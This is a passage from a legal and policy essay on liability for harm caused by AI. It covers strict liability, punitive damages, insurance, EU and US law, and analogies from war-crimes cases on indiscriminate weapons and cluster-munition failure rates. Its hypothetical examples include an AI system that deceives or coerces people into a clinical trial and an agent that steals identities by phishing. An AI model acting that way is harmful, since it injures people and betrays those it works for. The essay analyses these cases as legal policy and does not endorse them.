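Weil prefers strict liability because courts applying negligence law rarely ask whether somebody should have engaged in the activity at all. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. He likewise expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main paper, he adds that under current US law, declining to deploy a system does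 not count as a reasonable precaution.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable for negligence if it released a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. That standard would cover Birch, which skipped its tests, but not Cedar, which could have avoided the harm only by waiting.

Suppose a firm expects to earn $30 million from a release that will cause $50 million of harm on average, even with every reasonable safeguard. Under negligence law it owes nothing for that harm, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability it must pay for the harm and would lose $20 million on average, so it waits or drops the plan. Strict liability therefore gives the firm a much better reason to consider whether to deploy at all.

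Strict liability alone doesn't help with the $100 billion disaster. Weil's solution is to collect the money on an occasion when the firm can still pay. Suppose the flaw that might cause the disaster also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, one that a court can compensate in the usual way. If the court then adds $1 billion in punitive damages, the firm's expected punitive bill at the time of release is 10 percent of $1 billion, which equals the $100 million of expected harm from the disaster. The $20 million safeguard is now worth buying, provided it also makes the smaller accident less likely or persuades the court that the risk of disaster was lower. (The exact award would be $900 million, because the disaster would also cost the firm an expected $10 million through bankruptcy.)

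Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one claimant are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the firm should have expected its conduct to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the risk of the claimant's injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the claimant's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this figure over all the compensable harms.

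The award depends heavily on how a court measures CT. In the example above, if the smaller accident does $50 million of damage, the compensable harm expected beforehand was 10 percent of that, or $5 million. Dividing $50 million by $5 million gives ten, and multiplying N by ten gives the $1 billion award. But Weil also suggests a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $50 million, the award would be only $100 million, and the firm's expected punitive bill would fall to $10 million.

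In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. One hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. That gives the firm the right incentive only if a failure like this was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the total award would have to be $20 billion.

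Weil measures N as of the training or deployment, using what the firm knew or should have known at the time. So although a claim still requires an injury, the size of the punitive award depends on the decision to deploy. If South's accident leads to such an award, South pays for a risk that North also took. South could object that this is unfair. The best answer is probably the one Lewis considered, that both firms entered the same lottery. Weil's scheme also fixes a defect in that lottery, because the award grows with the number of people the firm put in danger.

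### Could courts apply it?

American juries can normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so Cedar would not normally owe them. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. He notes that some precedents allow high multiples. In *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the same victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, and that would include nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

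Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement. The constitutional limits would still apply, though judges might be more tolerant of an award that a statute had authorised.

A jury would also have to estimate N, which nobody can measure for an unverifiable system. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, N is $1 billion by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. Weil answers that every policy for reducing risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. He also says that juries can be wildly inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since a firm responds to the award it expects on average. This is a good reply to the complaint that juries are erratic, but it is less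 reassuring about bias, because without a measured risk nobody could check whether awards were systematically too high or too low.

Weil accepts that the scheme fails if disasters tend to happen without smaller accidents first. In the example above, with $100 million of uncompensable expected harm, a 1 percent chance of a smaller accident requires a $10 billion award, which is all the firm has. If the chance is any lower, the firm is judgment-proof again. A developer might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The fraction EP / EA is meant to discourage this, but it cannot do so if no compensable accident ever happens.

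### Insurers as gatekeepers

Because some developers may not believe in the risks, Weil would also require all developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A firm that could not persuade an insurer, or raise enough capital to cover itself, could not deploy. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. The requirement is much like a licence, because the firm has to convince somebody that the system is safe before deploying it, and deploying without cover breaks the rule whether or not anyone gets hurt.

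*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms and broader punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody will insure. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the example of nuclear power to argue that clear liability and compulsory insurance would fund risk modelling and the design of safer systems, though they would not replace regulation.

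The nuclear precedent, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, required operators of nuclear plants to buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public carries the risk of harm above the cap. Weil thinks a cap might make sense for a technology that regulators know how to make safe, but makes no sense for AI. Without a cap, though, an insurer has to price a risk that it can't measure either. If every insurer refuses, the insurance requirement is in effect a ban. Weil proposes starting with a low threshold for what counts as insurable and raising it when a firm shows it can buy more cover, which would reduce this problem. Risks above the threshold would then be left to punitive damages, which have the problems already described.

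### Tracing the harm to a developer

A claimant has to prove that the system caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which someone uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer, the firm that adapted the model and the user may all blame each other.

Weil replies that harm from AI is at least easier to trace than harm from one emitter's carbon dioxide, which mixes with everyone else's. Many states also let a victim collect full damages from any one of several responsible defendants, who then divide the cost among themselves. Opacity isn't always a problem either. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, says that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking inside the software. Investigators could probably trace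 the shutdown to South's system, but the victims would find it harder to show what South did wrong, which strict liability would not require.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder cases. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon. Courts might disagree, because they usually refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's control. Alexander and colleagues would place the blame at the moment when the developer gives up control. It would be odd if a developer could reduce its liability by making its model impossible to recall.

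Strict liability could also discourage small developers from publishing models, since they could not pay for the harm strangers might do with them. Weil answers general worries about innovation by arguing that the law should subsidise the benefits of AI directly rather than let developers impose risks without paying for them. But he concedes that liability does not cover some of the harm from open models. If a published model helps a rival catch up, and a third firm then neglects precautions to stay ahead, no court would hold the first developer responsible for the third firm's accident. He suggests that open models may need some direct regulation.

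### The European directive

The European Union has instead used the law on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

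Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under one of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is responsible for harm that behaviour causes. This is close to liability for unpredictability, but it applies only once harm has occurred. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If South had sold its system in Europe under these rules, the families of the dead patients could claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

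Several presumptions help the claimant. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove the opposite. This moves much of the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but the claimant must still prove damage.

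The directive keeps a defence that could matter greatly for unverifiable systems. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Cedar would certainly rely on this defence, since no available test covered the failure. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

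In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on the 1985 directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The authorities knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags did. Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence because the danger was known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. Developers likewise know that AI models sometimes fail in ways that testing misses. A court might decide that this knowledge defeats the defence, or that "models sometimes fail" is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect. If courts accept the defence, European law will hold developers strictly liable for defects in most AI products, but not in those that nobody could have verified.

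Open models get a partial exemption. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects.

### American bills on AI damages

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability laws would work better. The legal experts she cites doubt that these laws are strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Existing liability law is mostly negligence law, so relying on it would let firms release a risky system as long as they took the usual precautions. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability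 When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would expose both operators and developers to criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers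 say*.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a text for comment that she had not yet introduced as a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

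Two state-level proposals are closer to strict liability. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, addresses cases such as an agent stealing identities through phishing emails when its user only asked it to start a profitable internet business. The victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, without proof that it had neglected any precaution. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would go further for the worst cases by treating frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. Because firms are least able to pay for catastrophes, strict liability would need insurance or something like Weil's punitive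 damages to have its full effect.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing bills that would address company liability and require independent testing of advanced AI systems.

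## Rockets fired at Zagreb: when an inaccurate weapon makes the attack unlawful

A lawsuit over damage can't begin until someone has been harmed. But the law of war forbids some attacks from the moment somebody launches them, and one reason can be that the weapon is too inaccurate for the place it is aimed at. Milan Martić went to prison partly for ordering such attacks.

In 1995 Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia. On 1 May the Croatian army launched an offensive against part of it, and Martić responded by ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb, the Croatian capital. On the morning of 2 May, without warning, rockets hit shopping streets, a school and a village near the airport, killing five people and injuring at least 160. At midday on 3 May more rockets hit the national theatre and a children's hospital. That attack injured 54 people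 and killed two, including a police bomb disposal technician trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, convicted Martić in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007). The tribunal's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007) records a single sentence of 35 years for all his crimes. Most of them were part of a campaign to drive Croats and other non-Serbs out of Krajina, so the sentence doesn't show what punishment the judges thought he deserved for the rocket attacks alone.

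### How inaccurate the rockets were

The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, a mobile launcher that fires unguided rockets up to 50 kilometres. Each rocket fired at Zagreb held 288 bomblets, which it released 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground. Each bomblet exploded on impact and threw out 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres, so one rocket scattered about 121,000 pellets.

The Krajina army reported to the Yugoslav army that on 2 May it had fired eight rockets at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport. The launcher stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from the city, at the limit of its range. At that distance a rocket could miss by about a kilometre in any direction, and its bomblets covered about two hectares.

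A circle with a radius of one kilometre has an area of about 314 hectares. If a rocket were equally likely to open over any part of that circle, its bomblets would cover a given building about one time in 157. Even if the army had aimed all eight rockets at the same ministry, the chance of covering it would have been only about 5 percent. Real rockets tend to bunch around the aiming point, so the true odds were probably better. Of the three targets, only the airport was hit, by one bomblet that landed in a car park.

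### From the weapon to the crime

The charge most directly about the weapon was attacking civilians, which requires the attacker to have made civilians the object of the attack. Martić's lawyers pointed out that Zagreb contained military targets. The judges replied that this was irrelevant because the Orkan, given its characteristics and the distance it was fired from, "was incapable of hitting specific targets".

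The judges also found that those involved knew by 2 May what the Orkan would do to a city, and that by 3 May, after a day of news coverage, nobody could have doubted it. They concluded from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully made the population of Zagreb the object of the attack.

His lawyers also argued that the shelling was a lawful reprisal for Croatian violations. The judges rejected this because peace talks were still going on and nobody had given a formal warning.

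The inference from an indiscriminate weapon to an attack on civilians has a slightly circular history. The judges in Martić's case took it from the appeal judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, where the judges had relied partly on a 1996 ruling about Martić's own rockets. The tribunal issued that ruling, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces as *Rule 61 Decision*, six years before Martić surrendered.

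Another objection is that a commander might aim at a ministry and not care who dies if he misses. Duff would call this endangerment, but under the judges' inference it counts as an attack.

The objection hardly matters in Martić's case, because plenty of other evidence showed what he wanted. He said publicly that he had ordered the shelling as retaliation. The American ambassador had warned him six months earlier that a rocket attack on Zagreb would be a crime. His army chief, Milan Čeleketić, had told a newspaper that Croatia's "weak points are city squares and we know who goes there – civilians". A commander without such evidence against him could more plausibly say that he was trying to hit the ministry, so the case is a weaker precedent for convicting him.

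### The rules on attacks

The main rules come from a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds. The first is not directed at a specific military objective. The second uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one. The third uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. According to the ICRC's *Rule 12*, part of a study of customary law, the same definition binds states that never joined the treaty and applies in civil wars.

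A soldier who fires an accurate rifle into a crowd without picking a target commits the first kind of attack. Firing the Orkan at a ministry from 50 kilometres is the second kind. Poisoning a river that supplies both a barracks and a town would be the third, because the poisoner cannot limit the effects to the barracks.

Article 51(5) adds two more cases. An attacker may not bombard a town by treating several clearly separate military targets in it as a single target. An attacker also may not launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This second rule, proportionality, applies to accurate weapons too. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, and an attack can be lawful even if some civilian deaths are foreseeable.

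Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

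The duty to verify concerns the target, not the weapon. A commander who has confirmed beyond doubt that a building is the Ministry of Defence has met that duty, but he still can't lawfully fire an Orkan at it from 50 kilometres. Article 57 doesn't excuse him from article 51 if he has nothing more accurate, so he has to find another way to attack the ministry or not attack it.

The duty to cancel an attack could not protect the people of Zagreb once the rockets had been launched, but it was more relevant to the second day. By the evening of 2 May, a commander could no longer have honestly believed that the Orkan could accurately target a ministry, even if he had believed it that morning.

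### Unlawful by nature or unlawful in use

The judges' description of the Orkan as "an indiscriminate weapon" is best read as a finding about its use against Zagreb rather than about the weapon itself. They based it on the Orkan's characteristics together with the range "in this specific instance". The Orkan's main purpose is to hit soldiers and armoured vehicles, and if it were fired at a column of tanks in open country, a miss of a kilometre might endanger no civilians.

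The International Court of Justice (1996) faced the harder version of this question when the UN General Assembly asked whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The Court deals with the obligations of states, not with individual criminals, and it began from the principle that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". Some states argued that any use of nuclear weapons would violate this principle, because nobody can confine the blast, heat and radiation to a military target. The United Kingdom replied that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians.

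The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but they could not conclude "with certainty" that every possible use would break it. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records their final ruling that using them would "generally" be unlawful. They left open whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided it.

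So a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has no lawful use, and a single plausible exception defeats the claim. The opinion also shows what can happen when nobody has the burden of proof. The judges declined to accept the view of the states that defended limited use, because those states had not described the precise circumstances that would justify it or addressed whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. But the judges also declined to accept that all use is illegal, and the nuclear states kept their weapons.

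### If the rockets had hurt nobody

A state that fired the rockets would have broken article 51 even if they had all landed in the Sava, the river that flows through Zagreb, and hurt no one. The article bans the attack whether or not it causes harm. But a breach by a state is not in itself a crime for which a person can be imprisoned.

Article 85(3) of the Protocol lists "grave breaches". States must either prosecute people who commit these violations or hand them over to another state for trial. One grave breach is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Every breach in that paragraph must be wilful and must cause death or serious injury, so firing the rockets that landed in the river would not count.

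The Yugoslavia tribunal had a similar requirement. Its judges treated death or serious bodily injury among civilians as an element of the crime of attacking civilians. In an earlier case, the tribunal's appeal judges had not been satisfied that customary law at the time criminalised attacks that caused no such harm. Under that law, Martić could not have been guilty of this crime if his rockets had hurt nobody, and he would have been as lucky as North even though his decision was much worse.

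The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has a different rule. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what the prosecutor must prove for each offence, requires that the perpetrator launched the attack, that it "was such that it would cause" excessive harm, and that the perpetrator knew this. It doesn't require that anyone was actually killed or injured. The omission looks deliberate, because the same document does require death or serious injury for other crimes, such as misusing a flag of truce.

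The crime of intentionally attacking civilians, in article 8(2)(b)(i), has no such requirement either. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, quotes a Court ruling that this crime "is committed when the attack (or the act of violence) is launched".

Both crimes are therefore deployment-triggered in the strict sense, and an attacker whose rockets all fell in the river could be guilty of either. But article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Statute requires the attacker to know that the attack *will* cause excessive harm, and knowing that it might is not enough. A footnote in the *Elements of Crimes* also requires the attacker to have judged that the harm would be excessive, which judges must assess on the information available at the time. Read literally, the footnote means that a commander who never considered whether the harm would be excessive is not guilty. This would reward him for not asking,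 much as sparing Birch would reward skipping tests.

The Yugoslavia tribunal used two lower standards. For murder, Martić had to know that death was a probable consequence of the shelling, and the judges said expressly that a possible consequence was not enough. For "wilfully" in article 85, they quoted an ICRC commentary under which the word covers recklessness, where someone is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Mere carelessness is not enough. A prosecutor who can't say how likely a disaster was could hope to meet only the recklessness standard, which also requires death or serious injury.

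### Casualties as evidence

Even where a law doesn't require harm, a prosecutor will usually need it to prove the rest of the case. *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) notes that the Rome Statute almost always defines crimes of this sort by conduct, yet critics commonly cite an attack's results as proof that it was illegal. It accepts results as relevant evidence but argues that they should rarely be treated as indisputable. One faulty shell may cause a lawful attack on a barracks to kill many civilians, and a criminal attack may kill nobody because the street happened to be empty.

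The same tribunal also considered the Croatian shelling of Knin, Martić's capital, in August 1995. Artillery is far more accurate than the Orkan, so the judges could not infer from the weapon alone that the attack was indiscriminate, and they looked at where the shells had landed. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, about 600 shells hit the town on the first day, and the army fired another 300 on the second. The judges allowed a 200-metre margin of error around each military target, found that a considerable number of shells had hit civilian areas, and concluded that the shelling was indiscriminate.

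In 2012 the appeal judges held that the trial judges had not properly explained where the 200 metres came from. They acquitted both generals who had been convicted, by three votes to two.

The one-kilometre figure in Martić's case was easier to defend than the 200-metre figure because it came from evidence about how the Orkan performs, and because the prosecution didn't need it to separate acceptable shots from unacceptable ones, as the 200-metre figure had to do. Any law that sets a maximum failure rate for a risky system raises the same question of where the number came from, although a legislature, unlike a court, can choose a number in advance and give fair warning of it.

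### An empty list and a political promise

The Rome Statute has a place for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but states have never filled it. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) makes it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, but only if a comprehensive prohibition already covers them and an annex to the Statute lists them. States have added crimes for a few particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, by other amendments, but the annex doesn't exist. A prosecutor at the Court therefore can't use this provision against anyone, however uncontrollable the weapon. (Separate treaties ban some types of weapon outright, including anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.)

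More than 80 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas at a conference in Dublin in November 2022. They committed to adopting policies that help avoid civilian harm, including "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when this may be expected to harm civilians. They also promised to take account of reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power, to train their forces accordingly, and to collect data on the results.

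This commitment applies even when the harm isn't excessive, so it covers more attacks than article 51(5) does. But the words "as appropriate" let each army decide what to do about them. The declaration remains voluntary in 2026 and creates no crime or court, and Russia, China and Israel were not among the states that endorsed it in Dublin. Its main use is probably to give officers and campaigners a reason to ask which weapons an army plans to use in cities.

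### How far the comparison with AI goes

Martić's guilt depended on what he knew about firing the Orkan at a city from that distance. The rocket worked as its makers intended, but a certificate saying so would not have helped him, and the lack of one would not have convicted him. States have a separate duty, under article 36 of the Protocol, to review whether new weapons are lawful. A similar rule for AI would not require testing or a licence before release, but it could hold a firm liable if it had every permit and knew that its system failed in hospitals.

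The Orkan's behaviour could also be verified in a way that a frontier AI model's sometimes cannot. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, in *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), calls it "an indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". Nobody could predict which street a rocket would hit, but an expert witness could tell the court how far it would stray. That puts Martić closer to Ash, who had an estimate of the danger, than to Cedar, who had none.

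A closer match for Cedar is a commander who fires a new type of rocket at a ministry in a city before anyone has measured its accuracy. Article 51(4) covers weapons that *cannot* be directed at a target, and this one might turn out to be accurate, but it seems fair to say that nobody can direct a weapon without some idea of where it will land. The argument under Article 57 is simpler. The army failed to take a feasible precaution if it had time for a test firing and skipped it, which is also the complaint against Birch. If no test was possible, the commander could at least have avoided firing the rocket into a city.

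That last demand is easy to accept for a rocket because everyone knows that a warhead kills people where it lands, and only the place is uncertain. Nobody knows whether Cedar's system will hurt anyone at all. A ban on firing rockets of unmeasured accuracy into cities also prevents only a few of an army's attacks, and the law of war is no help in weighing what the public would lose if Cedar's system were withheld.

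A court also can't infer much about a developer's intentions from its choice to release an unverifiable system. The judges could infer an attack on civilians from the use of the Orkan because a rocket's only purpose is destruction, and if it can't hit a military target, the obvious remaining target is civilians. An AI model usually has a legitimate purpose, and its developer would much prefer that it hurt nobody. Recklessness is therefore a more natural charge than one like Martić's.

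The judges' attention to place and distance applies better to AI models. A model that drafts letters safely may be far too unreliable to run a hospital network, just as a rocket suitable for open country was too inaccurate to fire at Zagreb. A rule about use could forbid the hospital deployment without requiring proof that the model is inherently dangerous. Such a claim would probably fail for the same reason it failed with nuclear weapons.

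The duty to cancel also applies to the firm if it can still switch the model off. Once South's system had shut down one hospital network, keeping the system running elsewhere would be a second decision, made with much better evidence, as Martić's decision on 3 May was.

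## Mines and cluster munitions: from reliability standards to outright bans

The bomblet that killed the police technician in Zagreb had landed without exploding. Cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter bomblets over a wide area, regularly leave such duds behind. Landmines cause similar trouble by design, because they are made to stay in place until triggered. Once either weapon is on the ground, the army that put it there no longer controls it, and the person who sets it off may be a farmer or a child years after the war.

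Governments have regulated mines and cluster munitions either by setting a maximum failure rate and allowing any weapon that meets it, or by banning the weapon however reliable it may be. Many governments wanted a failure-rate limit for cluster munitions but ended up with a ban, partly because nobody could show that a weapon would meet the limit in a real war.

### A failure rate written into a treaty

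The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is a stricter version of the landmine protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its technical annex, anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must be "designed and constructed" so that no more than 10 percent fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms together, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

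An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 intact after a month and up to ten working after four months. If exactly 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines. A battery is a good backup if the mine needs electricity to explode, because the mine stops working when the battery runs down, without any further action.

The protocol also allows hand-laid mines that never switch themselves off, as long as soldiers mark and fence the area, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear it before they leave.

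The protocol's rules for proving compliance are weaker. They don't specify how many mines an army must test or on what kind of ground, and they don't provide for inspectors. Members only report each year, and their reports can include the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. By the rule of three, an army would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none still working after 120 days to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 remain active.

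Article 14 requires states to impose criminal penalties on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. It does not require penalties for a breach that hurts nobody. If an officer scatters mines that never switch off and no one is hurt, his state has broken the protocol, but the protocol doesn't oblige anyone to prosecute him.

### Bans that need no victim

Many governments and campaigners thought this far too weak, and in 1997 they agreed the Mine Ban Treaty outside the UN convention. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008, and 94 states signed it on the first day, according to *Cluster Munitions and International Humanitarian Law* (2009). Both treaties ban use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Under the cluster convention, as published by the UK government, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to do any of these things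 or help anyone else do them.

Article 9 of each treaty requires members to take all appropriate measures, including criminal penalties, against anyone under their jurisdiction who breaks the ban. In Britain, the maximum sentence under both statutes is 14 years in prison. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a weapon hurt anyone, or even that it was unreliable. Because the bans cover stockpiling, someone can commit the offence years before anyone uses the weapons.

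These penalties would apply even to an officer whose mines all switched themselves off on time. The drink-driving limit likewise applies to drivers who could drive safely above it, because too many others wrongly think they can. There is good evidence that armies similarly overestimated the reliability of their cluster munitions.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. The artillery shells that Israel used to deliver it in Lebanon each held 49 and released them several hundred metres above the ground. As each bomblet falls, a ribbon unfurls and unscrews a firing pin, which lets the detonator slide into place. The bomblet should then explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse that lit during the fall should set it off a few seconds later. Several governments saw this "self-destruct" mechanism as the answer to duds, and the M85 as the best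 example of it.

Manufacturers and armies said that fewer than 1 percent of M85 bomblets failed. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 percent, which would have left about 760 duds among the 102,802 bomblets they fired. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total, but nobody had kept systematic records.

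A better chance to check came in summer 2006, when Israel fought a 34-day war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. According to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*, Israel fired about 4 million bomblets, the vast majority in the last three days. Most were older American types, but some were M85s. King, Dullum and Østern set out to measure how many of the M85s had failed in *M85* (2007). Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was a Norwegian defence scientist, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

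To calculate a failure rate, the investigators needed the number of duds and the number of bomblets fired. Israel had not released the second figure, so they worked it out from debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base section and often a crater. They counted these to find how many shells had opened over a field, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance workers searched the surface, then used detectors to search 20 centimetres down, continuing until they were 50 metres past the last item they found. They also photographed the duds to distinguish them from a nearly identical bomblet that Israel had fired, which had no self-destruct mechanism.

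The researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail. Three had enough evidence for a firm figure.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures are conservative. The first site probably received three shells instead of four, which would put its rate at about 13 percent. The researchers also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because they wanted to measure the bomblet's failure rate, not the shell's. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds, and including them would raise that site's rate to 25 percent.

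The table covers only eight shells, all at sites where somebody had already reported duds, so the researchers would never have heard of a shell that worked perfectly. At another site, a different clearance group quickly estimated 1.5 to 3 percent, though it expected a full search to find more duds. So 10 percent is not a reliable average for the whole war, and King and colleagues said they weren't trying to calculate one.

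The results are still very hard to reconcile with a 1 percent failure rate. If each bomblet had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Bomblets from the same shell may well fail together, since they are the same age and undergo the same stresses. But in that case some shells would have failure rates far above the 1 percent average, and the average would not help a farmer whose field lay under one of them.

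### Why the tests missed the problem

In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85s at a mountain range with sensors that recorded every explosion. It found 104 duds, a rate of 1.11 percent. That is slightly too high to support a claim of less than 1 percent. It is also far below 10 percent, and the sample was too large for chance to explain that gap.

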